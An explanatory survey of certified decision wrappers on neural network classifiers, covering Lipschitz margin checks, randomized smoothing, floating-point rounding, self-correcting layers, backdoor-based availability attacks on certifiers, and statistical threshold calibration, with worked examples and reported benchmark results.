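# Certified decision wrappers on neural networks, and whether their certificates hold in practice

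## What a certified decision wrapper is and what its certificate claims

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, gives each possible answer a score, and picks the answer with the highest score as its decision. Small changes to the input, often too small for a person to notice, can change that decision. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples, and new attacks have broken most defences against them. A certified decision wrapper is a small checking layer on top of an ordinary trained network. It lets a decision through only when it can certify a stated property of that decision, usually that no change to the input within a fixed distance would alter the decision. When the check fails, the wrapper refuses or hands the input to something else.

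### Score function, acceptance rule and fallback

A wrapper has three parts: a score function, an acceptance rule and a fallback. The score function is the trained network, treated as a map from an input to a list of numbers. The acceptance rule is the check on those numbers, and the fallback is what happens to an input that fails it. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, combined the three in one network by adding an extra output that means "cannot certify" and that outscores every real answer whenever the check fails. They point out that this works the same way as composing a model with a routine that returns only certifiable predictions.

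For example, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Its score function is a network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons each that produces ten scores. The acceptance rule accepts the digit only if every margin, the lead of the top score over each of the other nine, exceeds a threshold calculated in advance from the network's weights. The perturbation radius, written epsilon, is 0.3, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one pixel by 0.3, or all 784 pixels by about 0.011 each. The rule certified 95.74% of the 10,000 test images and left the other 426 to the fallback.

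When a wrapper cannot certify an answer, the simplest fallback is to give none. Passing the input to a second classifier can produce more answers, but it can also invalidate the guarantee. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades, in which the first network able to certify its own answer supplies the answer for the whole system. Suppose network A cannot certify its answer on some image, so the cascade returns network B's certified answer, "7". On a slightly different image, A may certify the answer "1". Each network's certificate is valid for that network, but a tiny change to the image has changed the system's certified answer. In tests on real models, the paper's attack found such a nearby image for up to 88% of the samples that a cascade had certified and classified correctly. One cascade that supposedly had certified, correct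 answers on 97% of its test set fell to 11% accuracy under attack. A certificate therefore has to cover the wrapper together with its fallback. Refusing to answer is safe because a nearby input may lose its answer but cannot receive a different one.

The main reason to certify a thin layer instead of verifying the network itself is that it takes far less computation. Tools that reason symbolically about a whole network face a problem that is NP-complete for common architectures, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Leino and colleagues report that most such tools need several orders of magnitude more time than an ordinary run of the network, and that on moderately large image networks they time out after minutes or hours, or run out of memory. The digit reader's certifier computed its thresholds once, in 17 minutes. After that, each decision took about 8 milliseconds, including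 reading and printing text, and this figure does not depend on the size of the network. For ten scores, the check takes fewer than 50 comparisons and about ten multiplications.

A program that short can also be proved correct. Formally verifying software takes roughly ten times the effort of writing it, so a complicated verifier is hard to prove correct. Tobler and colleagues borrowed an approach from certifying computation, which leaves the complicated algorithm unproved and instead proves the correctness of a small checker that examines each of its outputs. They did this for both the acceptance rule and the code that computes the thresholds, since a correct comparison against a wrong threshold would be useless.

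### Certain, probable, or true on average

Certificates differ in the strength of their guarantees. The digit reader's certificates are deterministic, which means that if the proof's assumptions hold, no change within the radius can alter the decision on the certified image.

Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, takes the majority answer, and derives a radius from the size of the majority. Because the vote is only a sample, the certificate for that input can fail, with a probability that the user chooses beforehand. If the vote is too close to certify an answer at the chosen confidence, there is no radius, so *Robust Privacy* (2026) counts the query as an abstention. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual false-positive rate below 0.1% and argues that even this disqualifies the method where guarantees must be absolute. Lowering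 the rate takes more noisy copies, and the method already needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. The objection is strongest when an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly, because each new draw of noise is another chance of a false certificate.

A marginal guarantee is even weaker, because it holds on average over future inputs, not for any particular one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept this weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. They replace the smoothing certificate with a faster stand-in, tuned on a sample of unlabelled inputs so that false approvals stay, on average, at or below a chosen level alpha. A false approval is an input that the stand-in accepts although a perturbation has flipped the decision. On ImageNet photographs, with alpha at 5%, the stand-in certified 56% of inputs using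 one network run for the certification step. Smoothing certified 70% using 1,950 runs for that step.

Alpha is a share of all inputs, not of accepted inputs. If a wrapper accepts 56% of inputs and alpha is 5%, up to almost 9% of its acceptances can be false. The guarantee is also an average, so failures can be more common in some groups than in others. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), which covers the statistical theory behind such guarantees, describes a population with two subgroups in which one systematically gets less than the stated coverage and the other gets more.

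Better statistics cannot close this gap completely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) starts from the known result that exact guarantees for a given individual are impossible without assumptions about how the data are generated. Weaker guarantees are possible. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses Markov's inequality, among other tools, to limit how unevenly failures can be spread across inputs. If the average failure rate is 5%, at most a tenth of inputs can have a failure rate of one half or more, but the bound does not protect people whose inputs fall in that tenth.

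### An unchanged decision can still be wrong

A robustness certificate, however strong, covers whether the decision would change for nearby inputs, not whether it is correct. The word "certified" can lead people to confuse the two. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the difference with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Because its decision never changes, every input is certified even though the answers are useless.

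They also point out that an adversarial example can receive a certificate. If an attacker moves an image far enough into a region where the network gives a wrong answer, small changes no longer alter that answer. The certificate still guarantees that the original image would have received the same decision, provided the attacker stayed within the certified radius. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker went further, or rotated the image when the certificate covers only small pixel changes.

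The usual measure, verified robust accuracy, therefore counts only test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the wrapper also certifies. For the digit reader it was 95.40%, against 95.74% certified, so 34 of the 10,000 images had a certificate for the wrong digit. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, Tobler and colleagues certified 46.12% of the test images at a radius of 0.141, but verified robust accuracy was only 35.95%, so more than a fifth of the certified decisions were wrong. Certification does not correct the network's errors, and this network classified only 57.7% of the images correctly.

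### Sound, complete, vacuous

A certifier, the program that computes and issues the certificates, is sound if it never certifies a decision that lacks the stated property. It is complete if it certifies every decision that has the property. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A certifier that refuses everything is sound but is called vacuous, and in practice the word also covers one that refuses almost everything. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that one could attack the running network and certify a decision whenever the attack finds no change to the input that alters it. That method is complete, since no attack can find a change that does not exist, but it is unsound, since the attack may have missed one.

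Wrappers built on a margin check give up completeness for soundness and speed. They overestimate how quickly the scores can change, so they refuse some decisions that are in fact stable. For the digit reader, at most 172 of the 426 refusals were unnecessary. Several standard attacks changed the decision on about 2.5% of the test images, so true robustness is at most about 97.5%, which is 1.72 percentage points above the certified share.

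A certificate is false if the decision it covers lacks the certified property in the system as run. A counterexample proves this. It consists of a certified input and a second input within the certified radius, on which the running network gives a different answer. The qualifier "as run" is needed because proofs of soundness usually concern a network that computes with real numbers, which no deployed network does.

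### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most non-integer numbers in the form s × 2^e, where the significand s has a fixed number of binary digits and e is a whole-number exponent. Only some numbers fit this form. After each operation the machine rounds the exact result to one that does, normally the nearest. The unit roundoff, written u, is the largest relative error that one such rounding can introduce, and for a significand of p binary digits it equals 2^-p. Neural networks commonly run in one of these three formats:

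| Format | Binary digits (p) | Unit roundoff (u) | Roughly one part in | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 (half precision) | 11 | 2^-11 | 2,000 | 65,504 |
| float32 (single precision) | 24 | 2^-24 | 17 million | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float64 (double precision) | 53 | 2^-53 | 9 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

A result too large for the format overflows, typically to a special value for infinity, and the relative error bound no longer applies. That bound also fails very close to zero, where a tiny absolute error bound replaces it.

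Szász and colleagues illustrate rounding error with the expression 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The exact answer is 1, which double precision returns, but single precision returns 0. Single-precision numbers just above 2^24 are two apart, so the machine rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24 before subtracting.

The order of operations also matters. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, worked from left to right, gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Each neuron in a network adds up hundreds of products, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can even vary between runs. The same weights and image can therefore produce slightly different scores in two deployment environments. If two scores are nearly tied, the decision can differ too.

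Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors can accumulate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a standard bound that holds for any order of addition. Ignoring the tiny errors near zero, the error in a sum of n products is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the maximum relative error of a single rounding. For the 784 pixels of a digit image, that factor is about 0.005% in float32 and about 47% in float16. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a sound certifier has to allow for the worst case.

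### The two places where rounding enters

Rounding shifts the scores when the network runs, and it can also make the certifier compute a threshold that is too low or a margin that is too high. Researchers have built attacks that exploit each of these errors to produce false certificates. The two errors need separate fixes.

Rounding is easier to fix in the certifier than in the network. Tobler and colleagues compute with exact fractions, so their check involves no rounding. But their theorem describes a network that runs in real arithmetic, and they acknowledge that the actual network runs in floating point. Szász and colleagues also insist that verifying in exact arithmetic proves something about the theoretical model, which is a different mathematical object from the deployed network.

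Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that many existing neural network verifiers implicitly treat networks as functions on real numbers, and so are not sound for floating-point execution. VNN-LIB is a common language for putting questions to these verifiers. The new version still allows verifiers that assume real numbers, but whoever writes the question must declare the network's inputs and outputs to be of type "real", and by doing so accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Most certificates come with no such declaration, so one has to check whether each covers rounding in the network, the certifier, or both.

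## 2017 to 2021: accepting a decision only when the score margin is large enough

The threshold in a margin check is the most that the margin could shrink if someone altered the input within the permitted radius. If the margin is larger than the threshold, no permitted change can overturn the decision. Most of the research since 2017 has gone into calculating this threshold, which is easy to overestimate so badly that the wrapper refuses everything.

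### The check

Write f_j(x) for the score that the network gives answer j on input x. If j is the top answer and i is a rival, the margin between them is m(x) = f_j(x) − f_i(x). Let L be a Lipschitz constant for this margin, so that for any two inputs x and x′:

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

At any x′ within epsilon of x, the margin is at least m(x) − L × epsilon. If m(x) is greater than L × epsilon, the margin at x′ is still positive, so j still scores higher than i. If the same holds for every rival, the decision at x′ is still j.

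Suppose a network scores its top answer 2.4 and its only rival 1.0, and L, the most the margin can shrink per unit of input change, is 4. The margin is 1.4. At a radius of 0.3 the margin can shrink by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the wrapper accepts the decision. At 0.4 the bound is 1.6, which exceeds the margin, so the wrapper refuses, even though the decision may be stable. The wrapper accepts only at radii below the margin divided by L, here 0.35.

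With more than two answers, the wrapper may have to refuse because of an answer that scores below the runner-up. Suppose we add a third answer that scores 0.5, and its margin against the top answer has an L of 7. That margin is 1.9, but it could shrink by 2.1 at a radius of 0.3. The wrapper now has to refuse at that radius, even though the runner-up cannot overtake the top answer there.

All this treats the scores as exact numbers; Murray later added an allowance for rounding in the network.

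### Building L from the weights

Each layer of a network works on the output of the one before. If one layer can magnify a change by at most 2 and the next by at most 1.25, the two together can magnify it by at most 2.5. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the greatest possible magnification is the matrix's spectral norm. Constants added by the layer don't affect this, because they cancel when one output is subtracted from another. Most networks apply a ReLU between these layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU never magnifies a change, so its factor is 1.

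The last layer needs separate treatment, because only the difference between two scores matters. Each score comes from multiplying the previous layer's output by one row of weights, w_j for the top answer and w_i for the rival. The margin therefore depends on the difference of the two rows, and

L = (length of w_j − w_i) × (product of the spectral norms of the earlier layers)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this formula to certify its networks. The L of 4 in the example results if the earlier layers magnify changes in the input by a factor of at most 2.5 and the two output rows are (1.0, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.5). The rows differ by (1.6, 0), which has length 1.6, and 1.6 × 2.5 = 4.

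A cruder method bounds each score separately, assuming that the top score falls as fast as it can while the rival's rises as fast as it can. The two rows have lengths of about 1.12 and 0.78, so this gives an L of about 4.75. The wrapper would then refuse the example even at 0.3, since 4.75 × 0.3 is about 1.42. This L is larger than necessary because the second weight is the same in both rows, so it moves both scores together and cannot affect the margin, but the separate bounds count it twice.

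Even the better formula overestimates how sensitive the network is. Multiplying the spectral norms assumes that a change always reaches each layer in the direction that layer magnifies most. If one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged. The true constant is therefore 1, but the product of their norms is 4. The formula also gives every ReLU a factor of 1, although a ReLU whose input stays negative blocks the change. Finally, L has to cover the steepest place in the whole input space, while the certificate concerns only a small neighbourhood.

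Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each kind of slack contributes. In an ordinarily trained network, the calculated L was about 40 times the steepest slope they found anywhere, and that slope was only 1.13 times the steepest one they found close to the inputs being tested. These figures are estimates because a search can miss the steepest point, but nearly all the slack came from the multiplication, and very little from using one constant for the whole input space.

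### From a local bound to a global one

The earliest guarantee of this kind came from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), who bounded the slope of the margin within a ball of radius R around the input rather than globally, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Dividing the margin by that bound gives a safe radius, which is capped at R because the bound does not apply outside the ball. They tried different values of R and kept the one that gave the largest guarantee.

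They worked this out for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers. In principle the method extends to deeper networks, but almost every path through the network has to be calculated separately, and the amount of computation rises rapidly with depth.

Hein and Andriushchenko considered a global constant, which one could compute once and reuse for every input, but argued against it. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions would determine the global constant even for inputs far from any transition. In their tests, the local bound always gave the larger guarantee, on average up to eight times larger. Since these networks had only one hidden layer, they thought it obvious that global constants would be too coarse for deep ones. But they compared two calculated bounds, so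 the eightfold gap includes slack from multiplying norms as well as any real difference between local and global slopes.

Tsuzuku and colleagues kept the global constant but changed how the network is trained. During training they add √2 × c × L to every score except the correct one, where c is the radius they want to certify. L here bounds how far the whole list of scores can move per unit of change in the input, and the √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. The network does well in training only if the correct score is still the highest after this addition, which rewards both wide margins and a small L.

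On a small image network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, the median change an attack needed to fool the ordinarily trained version was 0.97. The ratio of the calculated L to the steepest slope found fell from 40 to about 1.4.

This training lowers accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer network's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, and half the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. When Tsuzuku and colleagues changed the network and trained it to push the median radius above 0.08, accuracy dropped to 86%. If c is large enough, the network with the lowest training loss gives the same answer for every input.

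### Adding "not certified" as an answer

The globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues have an extra "not certified" output. To compute its score, the network adds to each rival's score the most by which the top answer's margin over that rival could shrink within the radius, then takes the highest sum. In the two-answer example at a radius of 0.3, this score is 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2, which is below the top answer's 2.4, so the answer is certified. At a radius of 0.4 the score is 2.6, so the network returns "not certified".

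When refusal is an ordinary output, standard training discourages it, because no training image has "not certified" as its correct label and every refusal therefore counts as an error. Leino and colleagues got even better results from a training objective with two adjustable parts, one for correct answers and one for certifiable ones.

They call such a network globally robust. An ordinary classifier that gives more than one answer cannot be globally robust, because inputs on the boundaries between its answers are not stable. The extra output turns each boundary into a strip of refusals. Inputs with different answers certified at radius epsilon always lie more than 2 × epsilon apart. If two certified inputs were no more than 2 × epsilon apart, the point halfway between them would be within epsilon of both, so both certificates would fix the decision at that point and the two decisions would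 have to be the same.

Leino and colleagues also proved a theorem that bears on Hein and Andriushchenko's objection. If a classifier can certify a finite set of inputs with local constants, then another classifier makes the same decisions on those inputs and certifies all of them with a single global constant. The second classifier's score rises at a constant rate with distance from the nearest boundary, so its local and global constants are equal.

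The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. In practice, training partly succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the calculated constant was on the order of ten million for an ordinarily trained network and 15.8 for a globally robust one. At a radius of 0.141, a constant of ten million requires a margin of more than a million, while 15.8 requires about 2.2. The steepest slope that a search found anywhere in the globally robust network was 11.0, and the average near the test images was 3.7. Using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would have raised verified robust accuracy from 58% to about 64%, but a slope found by searching is not a sound bound.

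These were the results in 2021, next to the best earlier deterministic method in the comparison:

| Test set | Radius | Best earlier method | Leino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 47.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 51.3% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.141 | 20.1% | 22.4% |

The percentages are verified robust accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks scored zero on every one of these tests, so adding the check to an existing network can't be expected to give useful certificates. Training for the check also reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the globally robust network classified 77.0% of the images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

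The probabilistic certificates of randomized smoothing did better on CIFAR-10, with 64.2%, but took more than ten hours for the whole test set, compared with 0.4 seconds for the margin check. That speed depends on computing the spectral norms in advance with an iterative routine. Tobler and colleagues later found faults in the code of this 2021 certifier.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

One way to reduce the slack is to build the network's layers from orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. Each has a spectral norm of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. Multiplying the matrices' norms therefore doesn't overestimate the norm of their product, as it can when matrices stretch different directions most. An ordinary training step destroys orthogonality, though, and earlier methods needed a lot of computation to maintain it.

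*LipNeXt* makes training with orthogonal matrices computationally practical for networks of one to two billion parameters. Each training step moves a matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, using a short approximation to the exact formula. The small errors this leaves could accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The certificates rely on orthogonality, so they become less exact if the weights stored in a deployed network deviate from it.

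The network also has to compare neighbouring parts of an image, usually with a convolution, a small filter that slides across the image. The paper proves that a filter acting on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves length only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. *LipNeXt* therefore replaces convolutions with shifts of some channels by one position. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

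As of January 2026 its best results were as follows:

| Test set | Radius | Accuracy | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.141 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR rows come from a network that also trained on computer-generated images. Without those images, verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2% at the small radius, still well above the 58.4% reached in 2021. The extra data matter because larger networks overfit. When *LipNeXt* grew from 64 million to 256 million parameters on the original images alone, verified robust accuracy rose at a radius of 0.141 but fell from 45.9% to 43.3% at 0.424.

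On ImageNet, *LipNeXt*'s gain depends heavily on the radius. At a radius of 1, the previous Lipschitz-based result was 14.2%. At 0.141, *LipNeXt* was only half a point ahead of BRONet, an earlier and much smaller network. BRONet had reached 40.7% using generated images, while *LipNeXt* used none on this test.

The gap between the last two columns is the share of inputs that the network gets right but the wrapper rejects. For someone running a wrapper, it matters as much as the certified figure. On ImageNet at the small radius, the gap is 15.8% of all photographs, or more than a quarter of the network's correct answers. At a radius of 1, it is nearly half of the correct answers. Margin checks have become much better, but on hard image sets they still send many inputs to the fallback even when nobody is attacking.

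### Correcting an answer instead of refusing it

Some systems cannot tolerate refusals. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of them, because an error message doesn't help an aircraft in flight. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its developers proposed replacing a two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small neural networks to save memory.

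*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) attaches a layer that repairs the scores instead. The layer enforces rules that constrain the order of the scores when the input meets a given condition. Under one ACAS Xu rule, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The order below the top place matters because the system allows for imprecise sensors by combining scores over several possible positions before it picks an advisory.

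Suppose that rule applies and the five scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, with "clear of conflict" first. Its score of 100 is the lowest, which breaks the rule. The layer searches for an order that satisfies the rule, starting with those that keep the network's top advisory on top. It places "clear of conflict" above the third advisory and reassigns the same five scores to match the new order: 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. The rule now holds, and the advisory with 900 is still on top.

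When several rules apply at once, they may conflict. To check, the layer treats each requirement as an arrow from the answer that must score higher to the one that must score lower. If the arrows form a loop, no ordering of the scores can satisfy all the requirements. The layer abstains only when every permitted combination of requirements contains a loop.

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 broke at least one of their rules before correction, and none did afterwards. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but the original networks had supplied the test labels, so this shows only that the layer never changed the top answer on the test inputs. A second benchmark, on detecting collisions, is more informative. The corrected network met all 500 constraints, up from 328, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Across the benchmarks, the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per run, a delay that does not depend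 on the size of the network.

This guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant, because the layer enforces the rules directly on the scores it receives. It also covers less, because an expert has to write the rules, and most of them exclude a bad answer without identifying the right one. Nor does the layer prevent a small change in a sensor reading from changing the advisory, as long as both advisories comply with the rules. Nobody can write a rule of this kind for telling a 3 from an 8, so a wrapper for such tasks still has to be able to refuse to answer.

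### Attacks that force the wrapper to refuse

An attacker can exploit a wrapper that refuses when in doubt by causing it to refuse. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that someone who can influence a network's training can later make its certifier refuse on inputs they choose. The attacker might supply the network, or might only be able to contaminate a small part of the training data. The attack does not make any certificate false.

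The certified share of handwritten digits fell by as much as 95 percentage points. For networks trained specifically for certification, the certified share of German traffic signs fell by a little over 40 points. Accuracy and the certified share stayed close to normal on ordinary inputs, so the usual evaluation before deployment would not have revealed the problem.

Some networks trained for certification kept most of their certificates at the larger radii, in one case on 93.6% of the manipulated digits. But accuracy on manipulated inputs averaged only 8.8% for that group of networks, so most of those certificates were for wrong predictions. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that such training pushes a network toward stable predictions even where it has learned nothing meaningful.

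Lorenz and colleagues adapted three existing defences against tampering during training. Two look for signs of a tampered network, and neither detected anything. The third removes neurons that are mostly inactive and retrains the network on clean data. It raised the certified share on manipulated inputs from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% on ordinary ones. They conclude that certifiers need defences of their own, and ideally a guarantee on how often an attacker can force a refusal.

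Their experiments used certifiers that track upper and lower limits through each layer, not Lipschitz margin checks. But a margin check also refuses whenever the margin is narrow, so there is little reason to expect it to be immune.

A margin check can offer part of the guarantee they ask for, but only against changes to the input. If the margin exceeds L × (epsilon + delta), every input within delta of this one will also pass the check at radius epsilon. In the example with a margin of 1.4 and an L of 4, a decision certified at radius 0.3 is safe from forced refusal only for changes of less than 0.05. Protecting it against changes of up to 0.3 would take a margin above 2.4. The check doesn't protect against tampering during training, because that can destroy the margins.

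Lorenz and colleagues advise designing the fallback for the full load of the system, not for the occasional hard case. A fallback that always gives an answer, such as a simpler model, lowers the quality of the whole system in proportion to the refusal rate. One that relies on people keeps the quality but can run out of capacity, since a person takes at least seconds to make a decision that a network makes in milliseconds. In their example, an app store scans submissions for malware and sends uncertified cases to human reviewers, so an attacker who forces refusals can hold up every new release. If an attacker made the digit reader refuse every test image, its fallback would have more than 23 times as much work.

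## 2017 to 2023: wrappers whose guarantee is statistical

A statistical wrapper runs the network many times and derives its guarantee from counts of the outcomes, whereas a margin check derives its guarantee from the network's weights. Counting errors on labelled examples gives a limit on how often accepted decisions are wrong. Counting answers on noisy copies of a single input gives a radius within which the decision does not change. Both methods use only the network's outputs, so they work on networks of any design.

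### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

The simplest statistical wrapper accepts a decision when the network's confidence is above a threshold. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these can serve as a measure of confidence. The hard part is choosing the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for choosing one that keeps the error rate among accepted decisions below a target.

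The procedure needs a calibration set, which is a sample of labelled cases kept out of the network's training, and a small failure probability, delta. It works like this:

1. Run the network on the calibration cases and sort them by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, count the errors among the accepted cases, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
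4. Repeat, halving the range each time. With 5,000 calibration cases this takes 13 rounds.

The softmax scores are often unreliable as probabilities, but that doesn't matter here because the procedure uses them only to rank cases. A poor ranking makes the wrapper refuse more cases or miss the target, but the calculated bound still applies.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the wrapper accepts m calibration cases and c of them are wrong. The upper bound b is the solution of

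Σ (from j = 0 to c) C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = delta

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing c errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. At any error rate above b, a result this good would be rarer than delta.

With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^m = delta. For 1,000 accepted cases and a delta of 5%, b is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. Five errors among the 1,000 would raise it to about 1.05%. Very low error rates need very large samples. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one decision in a million is wrong would take about three million cases without an error.

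Geifman and El-Yaniv set delta to 0.1%, calibrated on half of each test collection and checked the result on the other half. Some of their results:

| Test set | Target error rate | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

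The error rate stayed below the calculated bound in every reported test. Low error rates again required refusing inputs. On ImageNet, the wrapper had to refuse almost three quarters of the photographs to reach a 2% error rate.

Each round of the search increases the chance that a lucky sample makes a bad threshold look good, so the procedure divides delta by the number of rounds. With 13 rounds, the bound for 1,000 error-free cases rises from 0.30% to 0.55%. This correction may be too small, because the binomial bound is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, but in the search each next threshold depends on the errors just counted. The 13 thresholds tried could therefore come from a much larger set. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) divides delta by the number of all candidate thresholds, one for each calibration case. With 5,000 candidates, the same 1,000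 error-free cases give a bound of 1.14%. The 2017 procedure is still used, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) treated each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, from a list fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. Each threshold's p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the target. If the target is 0.5% and a threshold accepts 1,000 cases without an error, the p-value is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. With a delta of 5%, this threshold would pass if it were the only candidate. If delta were divided equally among 1,001 candidates, the p-value would have to be below 0.005%, and the threshold would fail.

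Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing delta among them. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones, and stops at the first that fails. It can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, which has probability at most delta. But a very strict threshold may accept too few cases to pass, which would end the search at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore left out of their ImageNet test any threshold that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images.

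The same method can enforce several limits at once. In one example, a wrapper limits both how often it rejects ordinary images as unfamiliar and how often the answers it does give miss the truth.

### Conformal risk control

Learn then Test makes a promise about the threshold it returns: except with probability delta, that threshold meets the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, promised less and needed a simpler rule. Let n be the number of calibration cases and alpha the target. For a wrapper that should rarely accept a wrong decision, the rule picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

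(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha

With 999 calibration cases and an alpha of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine errors. The calculation adds 1 to count the next, unseen case as an error, which brings the total to at most ten in 1,000. If that case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being an accepted error is at most 1%.

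That chance is an average over all possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses the target for as long as the wrapper runs. One test, on finding polyps in medical images, aimed to miss at most 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, which means that many splits must have been above 10%.

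The rule also requires that the loss it controls never increase when the threshold becomes stricter. The share of all inputs that are accepted and wrong meets this condition, because a stricter threshold can only turn an accepted error into a refusal. The error rate among accepted decisions doesn't, because a stricter threshold may remove correct decisions and leave the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Alpha in this rule is therefore a share of all inputs, not of accepted ones, and the same is true of the alpha of Zargarbashi and colleagues. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives an average guarantee for the error rate among accepted decisions, with an allowance for how sensitive the choice of threshold is to changes in the calibration set.

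### What a calibrated threshold does and doesn't cover

Unlike a robustness certificate, a calibrated threshold covers whether the decision is correct, but only for future cases drawn in the same way as the calibration cases. If one hospital calibrates a wrapper on its own patients and another hospital adopts it, the bound no longer applies. *Conformal Risk Control* corrects for this by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but exact control requires knowing how the two populations differ.

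An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. A wrapper with an error rate of 0.3% accepts about three wrong decisions in every 1,000, and an attacker who finds one of those inputs can submit it repeatedly. Every decision on the attacker's inputs is then wrong, although the bound for ordinary cases still holds. Calibration can account for attacks by replacing the loss on each case with the largest loss that any permitted change to the input could cause. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that this works on average, as long as attackers make only permitted changes. But calculating that largest loss is as hard as certifying robustness.

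Calibration accounts for rounding without a separate analysis, because the calibration run counts all the errors the program makes, including those caused by rounding. This requires the program to stay the same after calibration. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which calibrates a system that judges mathematical arguments with the proof checker Lean, states its guarantee for the complete frozen pipeline, from generating candidate answers to searching for proofs.

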